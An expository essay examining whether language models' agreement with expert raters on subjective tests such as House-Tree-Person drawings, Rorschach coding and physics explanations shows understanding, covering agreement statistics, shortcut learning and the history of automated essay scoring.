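# Does a Language Model's Agreement with Expert Raters Show That It Understands a Subjective Test?

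## Subjective tests, expert labels and measures of agreement

In a subjective test, a rater has to interpret the answers because no answer key determines the score. Examples include essays, job interviews, oral examinations and the drawings that some psychologists ask their clients to make. People have done most of the rating, with some help from simple scoring programs since the 1960s. Since 2023, researchers and testing companies have been giving more of this work to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, and often images, and can produce a score or a written interpretation.

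The model's results are often close to the experts' own, but what this shows is disputed. The model may understand what the test is for. It may instead have picked up surface cues, such as length, polished wording or a stock drawing sign, that correlate with expert scores but are not the quality the test is meant to measure. Or the experts may rely on those cues themselves, in which case a model that copies them well also copies this flaw. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what researchers compare and how they measure agreement.

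### Three tests without an answer key

The House-Tree-Person test (HTP), which John Buck introduced in 1948, is a projective test, a subjective test that infers personality or mental state from a free response such as a drawing or a story. In *Use of the House-Tree-Person Projective Drawings and Parental Styles Inventory*, a study of transgender young people, each participant received white paper, a pencil and the instruction "I would like you to draw a house", then the same for a tree and a person. In the full procedure, the examiner then asks what the test-taker associates with each drawing, requests a second set in coloured crayon, and asks about those. This takes 30 to 90 minutes in total, according to the manual's catalogue entry, Open Library's *House-Tree-Person Projective Drawing Technique*. In a later version, the test-taker draws all three objects on one sheet, so the interpreter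 can consider how far the drawn person stands from the house.

The drawings are hard to interpret. *Reasoning Like Experts* (2025) reports that therapists look at proportions, placement, line quality, shading and omissions. They may read a small or isolated house as a sign of detachment or insecurity, and exaggerated branches on a weak trunk as a sign of emotional instability. The rules vary between interpreters. Guo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the screening and predicting characteristics of the house-tree-person drawing test*, note that some researchers take a chimney as a sign of family conflict and others as a sign of warmth and openness to the outside world. Psychologists also dispute whether such readings reveal anything about the person.

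A situational judgment test describes a situation and asks what the respondent would do, or what the people in it should have done. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, use one of 30 questions that their employer, Acuity Insights, gives to students. In one scenario, two friends, Kendra and Alex, are leading a group project. Kendra pushes a strict schedule, while Alex wants the group to have more say in dividing the work. The student must explain how the two could have collaborated better with the group on a clear and realistic plan. Trained raters score the answer from 1 to 5. A high score requires collaborative behaviour, such as a way of handling the disagreement, and good spelling does not raise the score.

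The last example comes from a physics lesson. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) used 116 short explanations by ninth-grade pupils in Hamburg. The pupils explained why an astronaut who has lost radio contact on a spacewalk can't be heard when he shouts to his colleague, but can be heard faintly when he presses their helmets together. Sound can't cross empty space, but it can pass through two helmets that touch. An explanation gets 0 if it is scientifically inconsistent, 1 if partly consistent and 2 if consistent, regardless of how well the pupil writes.

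These tests are subjective to very different degrees. Nobody disputes the physics of the spacewalk, so the rater only has to work out what the pupil meant. For Kendra and Alex, the rater also relies on someone's account of good collaboration. For the HTP, even the rules of interpretation are disputed.

### From expert judgment to model score

An expert label is a score or reading that an expert gives to a response and that researchers use to train or check a model. Some labels are much better supported than others. In the physics study, one trained expert scored all 116 explanations. A second expert independently scored about a third of them, and the two reached 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1. Six more experts then scored the same eight explanations and again agreed closely.

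In *From Visual Perception to Deep Empathy*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 307 HTP drawings with interpretations by six analysts. The analysts' case counts add up to exactly 307, so each drawing has only one analyst's interpretation, with no second one to compare it with. The analysts also come from different interpretive schools, each with its own rules for reading projective material, so the expert label for a drawing is one analyst's reading within one school.

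The simplest way to turn a language model into a rater is to prompt it with written instructions and ask for a score. The prompt can also include a few scored examples. Feser and Tschisgale gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, the experts' scoring scheme and asked them to score each explanation 0, 1 or 2. Because such models can return different scores for the same text, the researchers ran every explanation ten times. Wen and colleagues prompted Qwen-VL-Plus, a model that accepts images, for a psychological interpretation of each drawing.

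Researchers can instead train a system on expert labels. Feser and Tschisgale passed each explanation through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. They then used the expert labels to train a classifier to predict scores from these vectors. They built nine such systems, and in each round, each system scored only explanations left out of its training for that round. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model, adjusting its internal weights using responses that experts have already scored.

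Walsh and Ivan's system uses a language model to check an answer for particular features, such as behaviour that shows collaboration. A regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight, then turns the findings into a score. The weights come from human ratings of 26,571 answers from 910 students. Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program of similar design, used regression to predict essay scores from word count, sentence length and punctuation.

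Agreement with experts is weaker evidence of understanding when a system has been trained on expert labels than when it has only been prompted, because training makes it reproduce the labels by whatever method works. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that a prompted model has no explicit tie to human ratings unless someone has fine-tuned it on them. Its agreement is therefore somewhat stronger evidence, though perhaps not as strong as it looks. In the physics study, for example, the prompt contained the experts' own scheme.

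### Construct, validity and reliability

A construct is the quality that a test's designers want it to measure, such as depression, collaboration or understanding of physics. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), issued by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, not of the test itself. For example, an essay score might be good evidence of how well a pupil writes but poor evidence of how well she understands physics. A score can mismeasure a construct by missing part of it or by reflecting something outside it, such as the pupil's handwriting.

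Reliability is how consistently a response gets the same score from different raters, on different days, or in different runs of the same model. Random error lowers reliability, but systematic error does not. For example, a misprinted answer key produces the same wrong marks every time.

Suppose two teachers score the spacewalk explanations, and both reward fluent scientific prose without noticing. One pupil writes, "In space is no air so the shout not go. Helmets touch, then it go through helmets." Another writes three elegant sentences about how the pressure of the helmets reactivates the radio waves. Both teachers give the first pupil 0 and the second pupil 2. If they score every other pair of this kind the same way, they agree perfectly and are both wrong. A model trained on either teacher's labels would agree with them too, and a third teacher who scored the physics correctly would look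 unreliable.

Real scoring systems show milder versions of the gap. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, tested a small language model as an essay rater and found its scores internally consistent, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92. They also found signs of unfairness when they compared the model's scores with human scores across essay topics. Feser and Tschisgale call agreement with experts necessary but not sufficient for valid scoring, since a model can match most expert scores and still mis-score a particular kind of pupil. Calling agreement necessary also assumes that the expert labels are sound, because a better rater would have to disagree with experts wherever they make the same mistake.

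### Measures of agreement

The plainest measure is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. With $N$ responses, of which $N_{+}$ get identical scores,

$$p_o = \frac{N_{+}}{N}$$

and multiplying by 100 gives the percentage. The figure depends heavily on how fine the scale is. Savage and Rebello (2025), in *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, had the model GPT-4o sort explanations into correct and incorrect, and report a discrepancy of 0 to 3% from human graders. On the three-point spacewalk scale, Feser and Tschisgale's eleven systems matched the expert on 67 to 78% of explanations.

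Percentage agreement also doesn't show whether a rater's errors are too high or too low, which would matter to a pupil being marked. GPT-4.1 agreed with the expert in 72.5% of its runs, and one of the trained classifiers agreed at almost the same rate, on 72.4% of explanations. But GPT-4.1 scored too low in 23.0% of runs and too high in 4.5%, while the classifier scored too low on 11.2% of explanations and too high on 16.4%.

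Then there is luck. If half of all explanations deserve a 0, a "rater" that awards 0 to everything agrees with the expert half the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The usual calculation, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, multiplies the shares of responses that the two raters put in each category, then adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

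An invented example with 100 explanations shows the arithmetic. Each cell counts the explanations that got that pair of scores.

| | Model gives 0 | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert gives 0 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Expert gives 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| Expert gives 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 40 + 18 + 12 = 70 explanations, so $p_o = 0.70$. Chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. Kappa is therefore $(0.70 - 0.38)/(1 - 0.38)$, or about 0.52. The rater that always says 0 would have $p_o = p_e = 0.5$ and a kappa of 0, meaning no agreement beyond chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also describes another definition of chance agreement, in which raters pick every category with equal probability. That would make $p_e$ one third here and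 raise kappa to 0.55.

Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 0 against a 1. For ordered scores most researchers prefer quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a miss by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of responses that the expert scored $i$ and the model scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, which is the total for row $i$ times the total for column $j$, divided by $N$. In the example, the two scores differ by one point on 24 responses and by two points on 6, so the numerator is $24 \times 1 + 6 \times 4 = 48$. The denominator is 122, and weighted kappa is about 0.61. If all 30 differences had been one point, with the same row and column totals, weighted kappa would have been 0.75 and ordinary kappa would still have been 0.52.

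By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as "good". The same table of scores is moderate by one kappa and good by the other, so these labels mean little unless the reader knows which statistic they describe.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that appeared up to August 2025. Most agreement figures, counting both weighted kappas and correlations, lay between 0.30 and 0.80, but the weighted kappas ranged from –0.10 to 0.97. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a model that marks every essay exactly one point too low still correlates perfectly with the expert. Li and colleagues did not compute an average because the studies measured and reported agreement so differently. In one study, ChatGPT's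 kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when the prompt included example essays as well as the rubric. Most of this evidence concerns models that are now old, with GPT-4 appearing in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22.

None of these statistics works when the expert's label is a paragraph of prose, as it is for the HTP. Wen and colleagues therefore used an embedding model to turn the expert's interpretation and the model's interpretation into vectors of 2,048 numbers each, and took the cosine similarity of the two:

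$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), it is 8/9, or about 0.89. The average over the 307 drawings was about 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

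A cosine similarity of 0.75 does not mean that an interpretation is three-quarters right, because the measure is not corrected for chance and any two HTP interpretations will share a good deal of vocabulary about houses, trunks and insecurity. Cosine similarity also does not cleanly separate a shared topic from a shared conclusion. An interpretation of the chimney as family conflict contradicts an interpretation of it as family warmth, but their vectors may be close together because both are about chimneys and families.

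### What it would take to grasp a construct

In ordinary answers, the construct and its surface cues tend to vary together. Across the 116 spacewalk explanations, the expert's scores for physics and for language correlated at 0.50. A rater that went by language alone would thus agree with the expert's physics scores some of the time, and no agreement statistic on ordinary answers can measure how much of a model's success comes from doing this. Measuring it requires answers in which the construct and its surface cues have been separated.

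That suggests a testable definition. A rater, human or machine, understands a construct to the extent that its scores change when the construct changes, stay the same when only irrelevant features change, and do both on unfamiliar material. In the spacewalk task, an experimenter could replace the correct cause in a pupil's answer with a false one while keeping the clumsy sentences, and the score should fall. If the experimenter instead corrected the grammar and left the physics unchanged, the score should stay the same.

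Deliberately changing one feature of a response in this way is a perturbation test. Walsh and Ivan ran several. When they added a second copy of each answer to its end, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82. Strictly, it should not have changed, but the padding did not raise it. When they paired the answers with questions about a different skill, the average rightly fell, to 1.69.

The definition requires unfamiliar material because a rater could pass the other checks with a list of features that happens to suit thirty particular questions. Researchers guard against this with a held-out test, which uses a task, site or interpretive school that played no part in training, prompting or tuning the model. Some philosophers think understanding also requires something that no such test can establish, such as conscious experience, and the definition leaves that question open.

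The HTP fits the definition less easily than the written tests do. An experimenter can rewrite an explanation so that it expresses a different understanding of sound, but erasing the door from a drawing of a house does not change the state of mind of the person who drew it. Altered drawings can show whether a model follows an analyst's rules for interpreting doors. Checking whether those rules lead to true conclusions about the person requires an external criterion, a fact obtained independently of the rater, such as a diagnosis or a questionnaire score. If the rules are wrong, a model could apply them faultlessly to unfamiliar drawings and its ratings would still give no indication of who is depressed.

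## The case that agreement shows understanding

Wen and colleagues make the claim about the HTP most directly. They asked whether a model that accepts images can "understand" the drawings, compared its interpretations with those of experienced analysts, and concluded that the results indicated "expert-level baseline comprehension". Their data support this only weakly, but later studies of other psychological material provide better evidence, and the main arguments for the conclusion do not depend on any single study.

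### Six analysts and 307 drawings

Two of the six analysts in Wen and colleagues' study, Yan Hu and Wang Long, have written books on interpreting drawings, which the study cites. The researchers removed identifying details from the drawings and gave them all to Qwen-VL-Plus with the same prompt. The cosine similarity between the model's interpretation and the analyst's was above 0.70 for more than 82% of the drawings. Wen and colleagues took this to mean that the model had captured the main features and psychological themes that the analysts emphasised.

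| Analyst | Drawings | Mean similarity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Long | 178 | 0.774 | 0.637 | 0.857 |
| Min Baoquan | 52 | 0.731 | 0.557 | 0.818 |
| Song Xingchuan | 6 | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.760 |
| Yan Hu | 35 | 0.698 | 0.618 | 0.787 |
| Zhang Tongyan | 32 | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| Li Hongwei | 4 | 0.604 | 0.558 | 0.678 |
| All | 307 | 0.744 | 0.557 | 0.857 |

Wang Long supplied 58% of the drawings, and the other five analysts average only about 0.70. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to the analysts' interpretive schools. Wang Long is a structuralist who systematically links particular features of a drawing to particular meanings. Yan Hu and Zhang Tongyan rely more on cultural imagery and clinical intuition, which may be harder for a model to match. This explanation is plausible, but each analyst interpreted different drawings, so the gap could also come from the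 drawings, or from how long and formulaic each analyst's texts are.

The study's abstract reports a similarity of 0.85 for structurally oriented analysts, but no analyst's average comes near that. The highest score for any single drawing was 0.857, and three quarters of Wang Long's drawings scored below 0.80. The study's text gives slightly higher averages than its table (0.787 for Wang Long and 0.748 overall), but the table's rows average 0.744.

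A bigger problem with the word "expert-level" is that it implies a comparison with how closely two experts agree, which nobody knows because each drawing had only one analyst. The model would be doing as well as a second analyst if two analysts typically reached 0.75 on the same drawing, but it would be well short if they reached 0.90.

Wen and colleagues then built a larger system from several models with different roles. One lists more than 150 visual details, and another assigns them psychological meanings using the writings of Buck and of Emanuel Hammer, who systematised the test in 1958. Others add social context and write a report. In one case, a 25-year-old doctoral student drew a figure with round hands and no fingers. The system interpreted the hands as an inability to "grasp", meaning that the student knows what to do but struggles to start. It also scored her self-worth at 52 and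 her vitality at 70. Wen and colleagues judge the system by such cases and do not compare its scores with a questionnaire or a diagnosis.

An earlier HTP system was evaluated by people who knew the test-takers. *PsyDraw* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) generated reports on drawings by 290 pupils at a Chinese primary school for children whose parents had left to find work. The pupils' psychology teachers rated 71% of the reports as highly consistent with their own professional observations, but only 59% of the reports on pupils whom the system had flagged as possibly at risk. The teachers' observations are closer to an external criterion than another analyst's reading would be. However, the teachers were judging finished reports, and it is much easier to agree with a description of a child than to write the same one independently.

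### Two stronger studies from 2026

The best recent evidence on a projective test concerns the Rorschach, in which a person looks at ten inkblots and says what each might be. Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, propose a framework for checking a model that codes these answers. Repeated runs of the model should agree, its codes should match a human coder's about as well as two human coders match each other, and its scores should relate to outside measures as human scores do.

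The researchers tried this on one code, Morbid Content, which applies when a response mentions something damaged ("a butterfly with a broken wing") or unhappy ("a sad dog"). They first refined a prompt using 60 responses that assessors had already coded. Then they froze the prompt and ran GPT-4.1 Mini three times on 2,176 responses from 84 hospital patients whose data they had not used to write it.

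The model made the same decision as the human assessor on about 95% of responses. The code is rare, so a coder that never applied it would have matched the assessor on about 91%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 to 0.74. Agreement on each patient's total was much higher, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94 to 0.95. This statistic is 1 when two coders give every patient the same total, and experienced human coders reach about 0.95.

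Pimentel and Meyer also checked both sets of scores against an external criterion. The patients had filled in the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire, and five of its scales measure depression, anxiety and similar distress. The assessor's totals correlated with these scales at 0.61 on average, and the model's at 0.66. Rorschach scores and self-reports usually correlate at only about 0.08, but the researchers had chosen patients who approached both tests in a similar style, because human codes were already known to correlate strongly with the questionnaire in that group. The high correlations are therefore little evidence about patients in general. The comparison between the two coders is still fair because both scored the same people, and the model's scores tracked distress at least as well as the human's.

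The second study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), concerns emotional support. A language model answered Reddit posts by people who were upset, and raters judged how far each answer soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation ("reframing"), or endorsed the poster's view of who was to blame. On 60 answers, two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the average of two clinically trained raters at weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for averaged ratings by members of the public. The public's majority vote also missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both clinical raters had marked.

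This suggests that the models were not just noticing what any reader would notice, but it does not show that they rate better than clinicians. The two clinical raters agreed with each other at only 0.40 on endorsement, but Chi and colleagues point out that averaging two raters removes some of their individual error, so the average is easier to match than either rater alone. They also used Qwen's own scores to pick answers that varied widely in endorsement, which tends to raise agreement.

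### Agreement without training on the labels

Qwen-VL-Plus received only a drawing and a general request, so unlike a classifier trained on expert labels, it had none of the analysts' interpretations to imitate. If two witnesses who have never spoken describe the same accident in similar terms, the natural explanation is that both saw it. Likewise, if a model and an analyst independently find insecurity in the same drawing, perhaps both have noticed something in it.

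*ADAPTS* (2026) reports a result that fits this argument well. Language models re-rated recorded clinical interviews for depression and anxiety. They ranked the severity of patients' symptoms much as experts had, but the scores themselves differed from the experts'. Agreement on the scores improved when the prompt spelled out clinicians' conventions. This is what one would expect from a rater who can already tell mild depression from severe but has not learned how clinicians score it.

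But the model and the raters may agree because they learned from the same sources. A model that has never seen a study's labels may still have learned the tradition behind them from its training text, possibly including the analysts' own books. Similarly, two astrologers who have never met will often agree about a stranger's horoscope if they trained from the same manual. Their agreement is good evidence that they both know the manual, but not that the manual is right about the stranger.

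Expert judgments can also influence a model through its prompt. Early versions of Pimentel and Meyer's prompt led the model to apply the morbid code to any fire or explosion. After comparing its decisions with the assessors', they added a rule that something must be explicitly damaged. They made similar changes for blood, skeletons and face masks, all without adjusting the model's weights.

So the argument rules out that the model fitted itself to the quirks of these particular labels, but the model may still have learned the same conventions elsewhere. A defender can accept that possibility for the HTP and still argue that knowing a school's conventions well enough to apply them to a new drawing is a kind of understanding, just as a person can understand the rules of astrology whether or not they are true.

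### Agreement across varied cases

A single surface cue can explain a few matches, but it can't easily explain hundreds of different ones. The best example is the Rorschach, where "spoiled lettuce", "a bug smashed on a windshield" and "red eyes, he's crying" all count as morbid but share no important word. Blood counts only if the response implies an injury. An intact skeleton doesn't count as a damaged object, although a list of gloomy words would surely include it. A coder that gets most of 2,176 such responses right seems to be using their meaning.

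The same argument is much weaker for the HTP study. HTP interpretations share much of their vocabulary, and Wen and colleagues did not compare the model's interpretation of one drawing with an analyst's interpretation of a different one.

A large collection of cues might be enough even where one cue clearly isn't. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's answers usually come from many mechanisms working in parallel, some dependable and some crude. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the earlier panels' notes and adds its own, some expert and some mistaken. The last panel must deliver a single verdict, which may be correct even though no juror grasped the whole case.

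"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. Another uses only the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither pathway can do the sum alone, but 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Someone who saw only the correct answer would probably assume that the model had added the numbers the way children learn at school.

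This reply undermines the inference from "no single cue could do this" to "the model must have grasped the construct", but it does not show that the model fails to understand. Several partial methods that check each other can be very reliable, and Queloz and Beckmann count such arrangements as a source of robustness. But a combination of fifty cues could match experts on ordinary Rorschach responses and still fail on an unusual one, where several of the cues mislead at once.

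### The standard for human raters

Testing organisations commonly train new raters on responses that experts have already scored, and let them work once their scores match the experts' closely enough. No one directly observes how the trainees think. If a close match is enough to trust that a human rater understands the scoring rules, refusing to draw the same conclusion about a model looks like prejudice. Turing (1950) made a more general version of this point about machine thought, noting that people can't directly observe each other's thinking either and rely instead on a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

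Holding the model to the same standard as human raters does not always favour it. Pimentel and Meyer compare its kappa of 0.72 to 0.74 with earlier figures for human Rorschach coders, which were 0.90 for experienced coders and 0.81 for students. When researchers put random errors into 30% of a dataset, kappa was 0.72. On individual responses, the model would rank below a typical student. On patients' totals, which clinicians interpret, it does as well as an expert, probably because some of its errors cancel out when the codes are added up. The standard can't be applied to the HTP study without a second analyst's interpretations.

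Queloz and Beckmann offer a reason for treating people and models differently. People who have one ability usually have related ones. A student who codes Rorschach responses accurately can normally also explain the rules, correct a classmate and notice when a patient is joking. Experience with other students therefore justifies inferring this wider competence from a student's agreement with expert raters. Models' abilities are much less even, so the same agreement is weaker evidence of what else they can do.

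This is a reason to test models more widely, and it would be weaker if they turned out to have the related abilities too. The Rorschach data contain small signs of such abilities. One patient responded to an inkblot by saying "Colors" and then listing several colours. The human assessor coded this as a response, but the model did not. Pimentel and Meyer think the model was right, since merely naming colours does not say what the blot might be. A system that only imitated assessors would not be expected to differ from them in this case.

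### Understanding as an ability

All three arguments draw on the philosophical view that understanding is the ability to do certain things reliably and flexibly. If that is correct, whether a rater "really" understands depends only on its abilities. The classic source is Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacks the idea that intelligent behaviour is the outward effect of a second, hidden performance in the mind. Ryle argued that when people call a chess move clever, they are describing how someone played and don't need to guess at a hidden mental event behind it.

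Ryle gives the example of a soldier who hits the bull's eye. Whether it was luck or skill depends on what else the soldier can do. A skilled marksman will hit the target or come close when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. He will also improve after a miss and be able to advise the man next to him. A modest collection of these performances is enough to prove the skill, though no single one is. Ryle contrasts such skills with habits learned by drill, which produce the same response every time.

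Ryle also discusses people who judge the performances of others, as raters do. "Understanding is a part of knowing how", he writes, and he says a critic of prose style must at least know how to write. On this account, the same competence lets someone tie a knot, notice that a pupil has tied it wrongly and work out where the mistake was. Language models do well on this test in physics, since they can explain why sound doesn't cross empty space. It is less clear what the equivalent competence would be for the HTP, where experts disagree about what a correct interpretation is.

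Turing proposed testing such an ability by questioning, as a teacher does in an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has only "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a machine about Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought few people would dismiss a machine as a recording if it could keep up answers of this quality. An examiner could question an HTP model in the same way, asking which details suggested insecurity, and whether a leafless tree would mean the same if the client had drawn it in January with bare trees outside the window.

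Some philosophers go much further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. The argument from agreement doesn't depend on so strong a claim, because a model could understand how to score an essay without wanting anything.

Philosophers who define mental states by their function disagree about whether behaviour is enough to establish them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two versions of this view, called functionalism, as applied to belief and desire. On the first, only a system's behavioural and cognitive dispositions matter, so programs built on language models would easily count as having beliefs. The second, psychofunctionalism, takes the relevant functions from the scientific theory of human cognition. On this version, models may not count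 as having beliefs, because they are built so differently from people. If understanding works the same way, agreement with experts could settle the question only on the first version.

Queloz and Beckmann raise a more practical difficulty. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and needs to know whether to trust its answer. The model has scored 95% on a medical benchmark, but it could have done so partly through shortcuts. She can't simply check its record on similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she asked the model. They conclude that trust in a new case has to rest on something inside the model that carries over from the old cases.

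Ryle would probably accept part of this. He thought a skill was more than a record of past successes, because it also covers what someone would do in conditions that have not yet come up. Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms could help predict that, and so could more varied tests. The HTP study provides neither. Wen and colleagues asked Qwen-VL-Plus for one interpretation of each drawing. They did not alter a drawing to see whether the interpretation changed, or ask the model to defend what it had written.

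## The case that agreement can come from surface cues

A construct and its surface cues usually vary together, so many different scoring rules give nearly the same scores on ordinary responses. High agreement shows that a model uses one of these rules, but not which one. Machine-learning researchers call reliance on surface cues shortcut learning. Testing companies encountered the same problem decades earlier in programs that score essays.

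### Many rules fit the same labels

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many puzzling failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all fitted the labels equally well, so even a perfect score on more pictures of the same kind could not have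 shown which one the network used.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. One image classifier recognised cows mainly when they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others. Animals can use shortcuts too. In one experiment the paper describes, rats seemed to distinguish fine shades of colour on the walls of a maze, but the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint.

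D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that labels may do little to determine what a model learns. They trained various systems repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers that start the process. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on inputs designed to probe what they had learned. The paper also describes an earlier skin-cancer classifier that agreed with doctors partly because it relied on ink marks they had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous.

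More recent systems still learn shortcuts, though not in every case where one is available. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) attached an irrelevant marker to some of the factual questions used to train a language-model agent. These questions required a web search, and the agent then ran many needless searches on mathematics problems that carried the marker. In the reverse experiment, markers that hinted at writing code were attached to mathematics problems, and they had almost no effect on factual questions. During training, the agent had improved steadily on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics, so it may have learned the cue only where its performance was improving.

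### The arithmetic of a cue-only rater

Some invented figures show how well a rater could do with a cue alone. Suppose the construct is writing ability and the cue is essay length. Length correlates at 0.8 with ability, and an expert's scores correlate at 0.9 with it. With every variable rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1,

$$L = 0.8A + 0.6u, \qquad E = 0.9A + 0.44v$$

where $A$ is ability, $L$ is length and $E$ is the expert's score. The term $u$ covers everything else that makes an essay long, such as fast typing, and $v$ covers everything else that affects the expert's score, such as her mood that day. Neither correlates with ability. If they don't correlate with each other either, length and the expert's score are related only through ability, and

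$$\operatorname{corr}(L,E) = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72.$$

A program that only counted words would therefore correlate at 0.72 with the expert. A second expert as good as the first, with independent errors, would correlate with her at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is not much higher.

The calculation assumes that length has no other link to the expert's scores. If length itself impresses her, $u$ and $v$ are positively correlated and the word counter agrees with her more closely. A correlation of 0.5 would raise its agreement from 0.72 to 0.85. If padding annoys her, the correlation is negative and its agreement falls below 0.72.

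A program can also combine cues. Suppose three cues each correlate at 0.8 with ability and have unrelated errors. Their average would correlate at 0.92 with ability and 0.83 with the expert, so the program would agree with her better than the second expert does. Averaging real cues helps less because their errors tend to be correlated. For example, a fluent writer of empty prose will probably score well on length, vocabulary and grammar.

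### Sixty years of essay scoring

Ellis Page, who built Project Essay Grade in 1966, was open about using surface features. He called the qualities that matter in an essay "trins", for intrinsic, and the measurable features he used in their place "proxes", for approximations. Ezzo and Bridgeman (2014), in *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE General Test*, report that people judged the program's scores nearly indistinguishable from those of human raters.

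The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate admissions, built its e-rater program in a similar way, using a regression to weight 11 features. Nine concern the quality of the writing, including grammar, word choice and organisation, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the topic. Some of these features are part of what the GRE is meant to test, which includes command of written English as well as reasoning. Others are plainly proxies, such as the average length of the essay's parts, which e-rater uses to measure how well a writer develops ideas.

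In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) tested a version of an essay-scoring program without its two topic-vocabulary features. On essays giving an opinion about an issue, the program's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.79, compared with 0.74 between two human raters. On essays criticising an argument, the correlations were 0.76 for the program and a human rater and 0.79 for two human raters. So a program with almost no information about what an essay said could match a human rater about as well as another human could.

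ETS had already invited people to defeat e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told 27 writers how the program worked and which words it looked for. The writers, who included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing specialists, tried to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays without knowing what each writer intended. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, three of them by at least three points on a six-point scale. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did so.

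The most effective trick for causing e-rater to make errors was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, or to repeat one with slight rewording. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay kept the relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Powers and colleagues report that across all 63 essays, the two human readers' scores correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. These figures don't measure e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays, because the writers were trying to cause errors. But they show that the human readers were using something e-rater didn't measure, which the high correlations on ordinary essays had not revealed.

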